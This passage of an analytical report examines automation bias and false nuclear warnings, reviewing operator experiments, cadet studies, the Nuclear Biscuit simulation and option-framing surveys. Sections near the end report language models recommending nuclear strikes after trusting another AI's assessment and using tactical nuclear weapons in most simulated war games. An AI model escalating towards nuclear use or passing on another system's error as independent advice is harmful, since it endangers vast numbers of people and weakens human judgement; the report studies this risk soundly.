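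A crew that expects to be hit may also set a low threshold for firing, because if the supposed missile is heading for the battery itself, failing to fire could get the crew killed and leave the city undefended. In the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, an imagined adviser reasons similarly about nuclear war, telling the President that attacking first offers the only chance of national survival, even if not a strong one. Ellsberg feared that with a low critical risk, a strike could seem rational in response to the highly ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

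His remedy was to make weapons harder to destroy, by putting them in submarines or hardened silos, so that neither side would gain much by striking first. Falcone and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the present American force. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. If that is right, waiting is less dangerous for the United States than planners once feared, and its threshold for launching on a warning should be high. An air defence crew cannot raise its threshold this way, because an interceptor is useless after the missile has landed.

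### Several people looking at one picture

Having several people check the same warning is a weak safeguard against a common-cause failure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three checkers misses 20% of errors. If they use separate information and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they rely on the same false information, all three may miss up to 20% of errors, the same as a single checker.

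Most crews would fall between those figures, often nearer the bad one. If 15% of errors looked perfect on the shared display, nobody could spot them there, and the three checkers together would still miss about 15% even if their other mistakes were independent. Adding ten more officers watching the same display would hardly change that, but one person with a different source of information might catch many of those errors.

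Falcone and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. They argue that the option of launching before incoming missiles land makes this more likely, because it encourages people to trust the warning system too much. They also warn that machine learning could remove an existing check. An operator who reads raw radar data can judge whether a missile is there, but software may report only whether an attack is in progress. If that report is wrong, anyone who receives it further up the chain inherits the error.

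The three members of the isolated battery crew share one screen, so their agreement adds little to the judgement of any one of them.

### How an alarm's record affects the response

Experiments suggest that people adjust to how often an alarm has been right. Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which participants used an imperfect alarm while also doing another task. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of true alarms, the rate at which people acted on an alarm without checking it rose by about 7 points, and the rate at which they checked fell by about 5. The two rates were equal when roughly 70% of alarms were true. The figures on checking come from only three of the studies, so the 70% figure is approximate.

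When people cannot check whether alarms are true, a record of false ones leads them to ignore alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms, they ignored many from the least reliable systems, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. They ignored far fewer when they could check, but a heavier workload led them to ignore more again.

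These results suggest that losing contact could make a crew more likely to dismiss the alarm if their equipment had a record of false tracks, and more likely to fire if the record was good.

Under a decision rule that Schuler sets out from work by Yang, a crew that loses contact may fire on an alarm it would otherwise have checked. Suppose the four possible results (obeying or ignoring a true or false alarm) carry equal stakes, and the drawback of checking is half as large as the stake in one result. A person should then ignore alarms with less than a 25% chance of being true, obey those above 75% and check everything in between. A person who cannot check should ignore alarms below 50% and obey those above it. If an alarm had a 60% chance of being true, a crew following this rule would therefore telephone headquarters if it could, and fire if it could not.

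The participants in these studies learned from frequent feedback. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 students playing drone operators found out after each of 100 ten-second trials whether they had been right. Warning crews see almost no real attacks, so they learn mainly from drills and false alarms. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that watch officers already tend to look for harmless explanations because they think a surprise strike is unlikely, and that an enemy could make them even more reluctant to raise an alarm by deliberately causing false ones. A crew's record with its equipment also comes almost entirely from days when the radio worked, so the crew can learn little from it about alarms that coincide with a loss of contact.

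### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold describes what a crew should do if it weighs the evidence and the consequences and is free to act on the result. Standing orders can forbid firing even when the estimated probability of an attack is well above the threshold, or permit it when the probability is well below. Fear can distort the estimate by making an attack seem more likely because it would be so terrible, although the formula treats likelihood and harm separately. The experiments on automation bias also give reason to doubt that operators always weigh the evidence before accepting what the screen shows.

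Some people refuse for moral reasons. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, argues that officers such as Stanislav Petrov distrusted their data partly because they feared the moral consequences of starting a nuclear war by accident. Petrov said he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. A very large C_false would fit his decision into the model, but any decision can be explained after the event by choosing the right costs. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions a decision depends on than for predicting what a particular officer will do.

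In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues needed to estimate the probability that leaders would launch on a false warning that had reached the highest level during a crisis. They found no applicable historical case, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

A second sensor can change the result more reliably than a better calculation. If the battery had another radar, equally accurate but with its own power supply and software, and that radar showed nothing, a crew that had wrongly reached an estimate of 83% would lower it to about 5%, below even the lower of the two thresholds. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, a US Navy officer, similarly found that for national warning systems, accidental war was not very probable under a policy of launching under attack but significantly more likely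 under launch on warning. As Barrett and colleagues use the terms, launching under attack requires signs from both satellites and radar, while launch on warning requires only one of them. They assume that both the United States and Russia would switch to launch on warning in a crisis. A second sensor offers even less protection if commanders count a dead sensor as a sign of attack, because one fault could then cause both the alarm and its apparent confirmation.

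Delay can also help, if there is time. Barrett and colleagues assume that operators need one to six minutes on average to resolve a first, unconfirmed indication of attack. They put American leaders' decision time under launch on warning at roughly 15 to 25 minutes for an apparent attack by land-based missiles, which would usually be long enough, and at zero to five and a half minutes for one by submarine-launched missiles. Without a radio, the battery crew may learn nothing in its ninety seconds beyond what its own radar shows as the track gets closer.

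## Experiments on operators who receive wrong automated advice

A crew with a dead radio can still check the machine's label against whatever else it can see. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested how often people do this when the machine is wrong. They usually give participants an automated aid designed to be right most of the time, then count how many of its wrong recommendations the participants follow. Most participants have been students, and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the experiments are better evidence about judging a warning than about deciding to hold fire.

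### Following the aid against the gauges

Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago did much of the early work, using automated cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that showed which button to press and when. The experimenter warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did.

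The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, for example by reporting a gauge in the red when it was normal. Those with the aid obeyed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, or about 65%, although a glance at the gauge or map would have exposed each error. Nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six.

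On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why they obeyed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, so the average alone would not have revealed the new errors.

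A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. On average, they obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and so could not watch the display all the time. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction nor telling students during training that they must check each one made a significant difference.

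Students who were taught about the two kinds of automation bias error and how to avoid them still obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 obeyed by students given ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce the number of events they missed.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this field in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's results also show the bias in teams, but suggest that the right instructions can at least reduce errors of commission.

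The evidence on experts comes mainly from pilots and doctors. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear safety specialists, describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. In controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated guidance in 6% to 11% of cases. Stein concludes that expertise weakens the bias towards automated advice but does not remove it. The difference between what some pilots said and what they did is also a reason for caution about surveys that ask officers what they would do.

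### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment using a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. The study appeared in a journal in 2024.

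Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten test rounds, five easier and then five harder. They had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

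After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In some randomly chosen rounds, participants received no recommendation.

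Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

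These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. They changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. That was not necessarily a mistake, because a picture with a feature completely hidden might not contain enough information to determine the answer.

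Horowitz and Kahn's later study of military cadets suggests that junior personnel might do this job differently from the general public. They had earlier defended using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do the job in reality and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course, offering a small bonus in course marks, and 236 completed the task. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

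The main analysis covered the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could have checked the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for the public, a statistically significant difference.

These percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was. The totals appear to include every easier round with an AI adviser, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make this mistake in them. The researchers also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, on only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. The estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Halving the original totals gives almost the same result, so most of the increase comes from leaving out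 the rounds with correct advice.

Even the regression includes people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. The relevant group for human override is people who started with the right answer and then had to reject the AI's advice. If first answers in these rounds were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, then cadets gave up a right answer roughly 10% of the time and the public roughly 35%. These are rough estimates because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not.

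| How often participants followed wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier rounds with an AI adviser | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, by halving the totals | about 8% | about 18% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice and a correct first answer, rough estimate | about 10% | about 35% |

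The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues infer that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that military education had not reduced it. The counts make this doubtful. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds contained correct advice, their 229 rejections would amount to 89% of those rounds. Cadets who got 77% right in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The figure seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those whose answer already matched the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. TheFIGURE therefore does not show that officers would ignore nearly half of all true warnings.

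It is not clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI are the reasons, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets had much more background in AI, but the regression showed no detectable effect of AI background or practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for both. West Point may select careful people, or cadets may have taken an aircraft-recognition test from their own academy more seriously than the public took an online survey. The public had also answered three years earlier, in 2022.

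Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But an army would presumably describe any warning system in service as extensively tested, so cadets might defer most to the kind of system they would use.

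In the control rounds, participants learned that their team could not reach them, but they received no AI recommendation to override and had no chance to revise their first answer. The study therefore does not measure how people override wrong advice when they are cut off from their team. The researchers could test this with nearly the same materials by giving wrong AI advice to people who believe their team cannot reach them.

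Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An air defence crew using automatic identification may see the label as soon as it looks at the track, and never form a separate opinion. Wrong advice might be more persuasive when it comes first. No one in the experiment had to decide whether to shoot, either.

### A false nuclear warning

An undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a situation modelled on Stanislav Petrov's. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators of varying seriousness, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive strike.

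After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group worked from the indicators alone. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, although the experimenter had written it. The assessments were reliable in all four crises for one of these groups, but the other group saw an absurdly high estimate in one low-risk crisis.

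In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail.

The samples were small. The percentages and the total of 113 participants are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, 3 among 34 people without an AI, and 4 among 44 people who had seen it fail. The true launch rate with the reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. The thesis reports that the difference between the reliable-AI group and each of the other groups was statistically significant, but it is student work, and other researchers have not yet repeated the experiment. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant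 relevant expertise.

The experiment also had no group that received the same wrong assessment from a human adviser. Participants might have trusted an experienced intelligence officer just as much after four correct forecasts. If so, the result would show that people trust an adviser with a good record, rather than that they are especially inclined to trust machines.

Unlike the aircraft studies, the experiment measured belief as well as action. Participants with the reliable AI gave higher estimates of the chance of attack than the indicators justified, so the advice seems to have changed their beliefs and not just their willingness to act. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61%. The threshold formula for firing gives that cutoff for someone who considers an unprovoked nuclear strike only about one and a half times as bad as failing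 to pre-empt a real attack. Survey participants may not have weighed the deaths that carefully, and a real commander might demand much stronger evidence.

Participants were also deciding whether to strike first because of a prediction, before anyone was under attack. The survey did not tell them they had lost contact with anyone. Most people with the reliable AI still decided against striking, as did more than 90% of those in the other two groups.

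The same thesis tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the scenarios, with ten runs in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model recommended a strike in the fifth crisis. With an assessment from an AI that had previously been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The thesis therefore recommends against feeding one AI adviser's output into another, because an operator could mistake a repeated error for independent agreement.

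### What serving officers say they trust

Studies of serving officers have mostly measured attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 and had far more experience than the West Point cadets. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine descriptions of an imaginary new AI-enabled technology used by the Army in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied the technology's features, including its precision, its purpose, the degree of human control, the casualties it caused and who regulated it, and used the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered.

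On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that collected intelligence, and lower for those used in strikes. Officers also preferred some human control to full autonomy, and international regulation to none. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues found broadly similar considerations among senior British officers in 2025. In a 2024 commentary, *Trust but verify*, he wrote that US service members were sceptical overall about teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent.

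These attitudes are reassuring only if they predict behaviour, which the conjoint experiment did not test. No officer in it had to spot an error or decide whether to accept a recommendation. The pilots who obeyed a false engine alert had expected to be more sceptical than they were.

### Remedies

The most promising remedy is to let operators see their equipment fail. In the thesis, a single failure seems to have lowered the launch rate to that of people with no AI. Stein also reports that in aviation, training with deliberate failures works better than warning people about failures, though it does not eliminate the bias.

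The thesis tested this remedy under favourable conditions. The AI first exaggerated the risk in a quiet situation, then made almost the same mistake in the final test a few minutes later. A crew that had practised with a flock of birds mislabelled as a missile might not recognise an airliner with the same wrong label six months later. Too many staged failures could also lead crews to dismiss real attacks, as participants did in the experiments on unreliable alarms. The thesis did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would still act on a correct warning.

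Changes to the display have mixed results. Kahn and colleagues conclude from Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias that the most effective designs make users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Skitka's "Verify" label shows that a reminder alone may not achieve this. A display that withheld the machine's identification until the operator had entered their own might do more, since the operator would have to look at the track first. But this would take time that a crew with ninety seconds might not have.

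Having the AI explain its advice is less promising. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people with little background in AI. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states in which deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below normal, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

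In experiments that Stein reviews, people who were made to feel personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission. Merely requiring people to follow procedures did not give the same protection. An air defence commander is already accountable for both the city and the airliner, so a stronger sense of responsibility could make the commander check more carefully without making firing less likely.

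Some of these remedies would work better than others for a crew that has lost contact. The crew would still have its training and could compare the machine's label with the track's speed and height. Verifying a warning independently would be harder, because the crew may not have the information that reveals a mistake. In most of the experiments, that information was on the participant's own screen.

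### Stress, stakes and long experience

A real attack warning would be far more frightening than any of these tests, and it is hard to predict whether that would make operators more or less likely to follow wrong advice. Stein describes time pressure, heavy workload and irreversible consequences as classic conditions for relying on quick, intuitive judgement. For a busy operator, the quickest option is often to accept the judgement on the screen. Stein also cites experiments in which time pressure hardly changed choices between possible gains but did affect choices involving losses, and a crew that expects a missile is choosing between losses.

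Stress can also make people reject correct advice from a machine. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew followed its own wrong judgement. Under stress, people may hold more firmly to whatever they already fear, so whether they accept or reject the machine's advice would depend on whether it matches that fear.

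Higher stakes could improve decisions by making people work harder. A battery commander has much more reason to study a wing tip for the full ten seconds than someone filling in a survey for a few course marks. According to the thesis, senior decision-makers are also likely to be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Surveys cannot settle this. Even a more immersive exercise such as the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of a president's decision during an apparent attack, cannot make participants believe that millions of people will really die.

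The case that long experience would raise the error rate is stronger. Participants in the thesis came to trust the AI after it made four correct assessments in a few minutes, while an operator might see a system perform correctly every working day for years. Stein calls the result "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking because they have almost never found an error. He expects it to develop over months or years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

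But experienced operators have also had time to see their equipment fail. A warning officer who has seen sunlight or a faulty circuit set off an alarm has had much the same experience as the thesis participants who saw their AI fail, but under real conditions. An officer assigned to a new system with no record of errors lacks that experience.

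## Simulated decisions to retaliate or wait

A person warned of incoming nuclear missiles must choose between retaliating and waiting before knowing whether the warning is true, and may have nothing to check it against, unlike most participants in the experiments on wrong advice. Researchers have simulated this choice with virtual reality, surveys and wargames. Few of these simulations include a machine that recommends a strike. They mostly measure how ready people are to retaliate without such advice, which matters because someone who already wants to strike is unlikely to override a machine's recommendation to do so.

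### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries an American president's identification codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, designed it with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and the disarmament group Global Zero.

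In one simulation, participants put on a headset, take the oath as president and sit at a desk in the Oval Office. Early-warning systems then report nuclear missiles on course for the United States. Borger (2021), in *15 minutes to save the world*, described people shouting at him through an earpiece and from screens while he tried to read three strike options, each on its own sheet of paper. The most moderate would kill at least five million people, and the most comprehensive up to 45 million.

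The president has 15 minutes to respond, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. Only about half of that may be left for the decision itself, since Riles refers to seven minutes to decide in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner. The deadline is when the incoming missiles would destroy America's land-based missiles. A president who waits would still have the submarines, and perhaps many of the land-based missiles, if the MIT simulations that Falcone and colleagues cite are right. The scenario therefore pressures participants to hurry more than the real balance of forces might justify.

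The threshold formula for firing shows roughly how much a participant would have to value those missiles. Suppose the smallest strike kills five million people, and the participant counts those deaths as the only harm from launching on a false warning. Someone who is 90% sure that the attack is real should launch only if launching at once rather than waiting would prevent net harm equal to about 560,000 deaths (5 million × 0.1 / 0.9). At 50% the figure rises to five million. Both figures are too low, because a launch on a false warning would probably also provoke a real attack. A prompt launch could prevent deaths on this scale only if it destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet fired or ended the war sooner.

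### How many participants launched

Most participants launched, but press accounts differ on how many. In one account, 90% of 79 participants launched, while Riles reports that two-thirds did, even when warned that the information was uncertain or might be a false alarm.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if both figures describe similar people making the same choice. Ninety per cent of 79 people is about 71, a result consistent with a true rate of roughly 81% to 95%, well above two-thirds.

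The two figures may describe different groups. Weiner and Kütt collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington. A Program on Science and Global Security seminar notice refers to one experiment and two "controlled observations". They have also demonstrated the simulation to many other people. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* mentions more than 30 senior congressional staff, who do not seem to have taken part in the study.

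The figures may also count different choices. Kütt told Borger that most people had chosen an escalatory option and very few had declined to respond. If "two-thirds" covered only the escalatory strikes, both figures could be right, although Riles's wording refers to any launch.

The Princeton programme expected results in 2024, but no published paper appears to report them. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions and the interviews afterwards, with release set for 1 December 2025. Researchers should be able to use those transcripts to count launches separately for the students and the professionals. Until someone publishes that count, it is safest to say that a clear majority launched and not to treat either percentage as an estimate of what presidents would do.

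The interviews may matter more than the percentages. Launching because the warning seemed certain is a different mistake from doubting the warning and launching anyway, and only the second is a failure of restraint. Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets before human survival. A president who launches mainly to avoid losing the missiles would fit that description.

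Weiner and Kütt also built the simulation to make people confront the consequences of current US nuclear strategy, according to Weiner in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. Global Zero campaigns to end launch on warning. The designers had reason to choose a scenario in which the pressure to launch is severe, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

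### Whether the list includes "do not launch"

Far fewer people launched in the student thesis's study of false nuclear warnings, even when a trusted AI advised it. Launching in that study meant striking first, which most people would find harder to justify than retaliating. Participants were also asked directly whether to launch at all, whereas the president in the Nuclear Biscuit has three sheets of paper, each describing a strike.

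Weiner and her colleagues ran a survey experiment to test how the list of options affects people's choices. Some people could choose only between strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when the list included that option, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente also write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose "no launch" when they see it, but most choose some form of retaliation when they don't.

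Neither account gives the number of participants or percentages, and the study was still an unpublished manuscript in early 2026, so the size of the effect is unknown. Weiner concludes that people who wanted to refuse lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had offered. But survey participants are used to choosing from the answers provided, and some may have assumed that refusing was against the rules. A real president would know that refusing was allowed, but might still forget under stress.

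*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Participants read about a war that began when Iran attacked the United States. The United States was going to win, but in most versions continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American troops. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, one that could choose a strike killing 100,000 civilians and another that could choose one killing two million. Later, both groups chose again from a list of both strikes and the ground war.

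| Share choosing a nuclear strike | One strike on the list | Both strikes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Group that first saw the 100,000-death strike | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Group that first saw the two-million-death strike | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Part of the rise in the second group is unsurprising, since a person can reject a strike that kills two million people and accept one that kills 100,000. But only 31.6% of the first group had preferred the smaller strike when it was the only one offered. When both groups had the same three options, the group that had started with the worse strike was still almost eight percentage points more willing to use a nuclear weapon. Some of its members called the smaller strike a "bargain" or a better way to go, and 169 people who had earlier preferred the ground war switched to it.

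Adding a much deadlier strike to the first group's list hardly changed its total support. This is evidence against the simpler claim that just listing different options raises the chance of nuclear use, which Daniel Post, a co-author and former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, made to Scientific American before publication. What people had considered first seems to have mattered more than the length of the list.

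These participants were not responding to a nuclear attack, no machine advised them, and they had no deadline. They could always choose the ground war, and did so in about 70% of all their choices. The survey is therefore better evidence that how options are presented can shift a decision than of how many people would retaliate on a warning.

A decision-support system could influence a commander without recommending anything. If its screen offered a large strike and then a smaller one, the smaller might look like restraint. If it listed no way of holding fire, the commander would have to think of that unaided. Weiner wants presidents to see and hear the option not to launch as prominently as any strike. Slovic and colleagues would add "pause and verify" to the options. An isolated crew may be unable to verify anything, so a plain "do not fire" would be more useful to it. A standing rule not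 to fire without an order serves much the same purpose, if the crew remembers it.

### Crisis games with experts

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a European Leadership Network workshop that varied the information participants received in a simulated nuclear crisis. The participants were strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals, who worked in groups through the same crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added an AI-based system that warned the groups where bias could affect their decisions, without recommending what to do.

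Participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. One said the AI "gave us confidence", while another complained of not knowing what it was optimising for. The most confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did.

The workshop was designed to prompt discussion, so its findings are mostly what participants noticed about themselves and each other. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so a group that behaved differently in the third round might have been responding to the warnings about bias, or might have learned from playing the crisis twice already. Participants could talk to one another throughout, and the cyber disruption made their information less reliable but did not leave any of them alone with a weapon.

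Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a much larger crisis wargame, with 580 players, to test what leaders do when they fear losing control of their nuclear forces. They varied whether teams had a cyber weapon against the other side's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable to one. Fear of this vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to strike first, but it did encourage some to pre-delegate authority or to automate.

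That finding is only partly reassuring about how an isolated operator would act. The players were leaders planning for a possible loss of communications, and they stayed calm enough to avoid a first strike. But some of their precautions would authorize a lower commander to launch after losing contact, or would leave fewer decisions to people. The game ended before anyone had to play that commander.

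In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War wargames and found that the American officials and military officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He looked mainly at first use, so the players may not have been as cautious about retaliating if they believed missiles were already in flight. Still, his finding is a reason not to assume that experts would launch as often as participants in the Nuclear Biscuit did.

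### What an AI adviser might recommend

People in a future crisis may have to reject an AI system's advice to escalate. The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played simulated war games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets in a limited area, in 20 of 21 games.

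The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike. Because a game with one strike counts the same as a game with many, the figure does not mean that a person consulting these models would be advised to use nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The models were also choosing actions in a game, and might respond differently if an officer asked them to assess a warning. Payne, the study's sole author, released it in February 2026 without peer review, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic*, a critical newsletter by skyresearch. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

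AI advice can vary greatly with the scenario. The older models in the student thesis were cautious in the final crisis, which was fairly quiet, unless another AI's assessment misled them. This is compatible with Payne's results, and together the two studies suggest that an operator could not rely on an AI adviser to be consistently cautious or aggressive.

*Devil on the Shoulder*, a June 2026 conference paper, argues that decision-support systems may push nuclear decision-makers towards escalation, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. A system that argued for a strike could have this effect even on someone who distrusted it, because time spent answering its argument could not be spent checking the attack warning. Games between AI models cannot test this because they include no person who has to reject the advice.

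### From the Oval Office to an isolated crew

A participant in the Nuclear Biscuit plays a president who receives an automated warning of attack, has the authority to order a launch, and has too many people talking at once. An isolated commander would not be urged to strike, but would also have nobody to point out that the warning might be false.

A president also has the authority to order retaliation, whereas many isolated crews would have to break a rule to fire, and some could not fire at all without a code. People who launch when the decision is theirs might well hold fire when their orders forbid it, so the simulation is probably better evidence about commanders with pre-delegated authority than about crews under hold by default. The simulation also did not include decisions to fire an interceptor to protect a city.

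Few participants in these studies were serving officers. A June 2025 survey reported by UMass Amherst comes closer. It asked Americans with military training to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city. Of the respondents, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse, and 14% gave another answer, often expressing reluctance. But refusing in a survey has no consequences, and the question described an order from superiors, which an isolated crew might not receive.

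Outside influence can also sway experienced professionals. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. Policymakers were more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country if they learned that the public supported it. An officer without communications could not receive such news during an attack, but could have picked up the public's views beforehand.

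Individual temperament may matter more for one isolated commander than for a large group. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored participants on eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty. Those who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Armed forces select and train their nuclear officers, which could narrow these differences. If the differences remain, the outcome of a false alarm could depend heavily on who is on duty.

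Because nobody really dies, some participants may launch out of curiosity, or because someone who puts on a headset to play the president in a nuclear crisis expects to use the president's powers. Waiting can feel like failing to take part. Researchers could make launching less tempting by giving participants who wait just as much to do, such as questioning the sensor operators or speaking to the other side. The lack of real danger could also make participants less likely to launch, since a frightened person who expected to be killed within minutes might retaliate more quickly than a calm volunteer.

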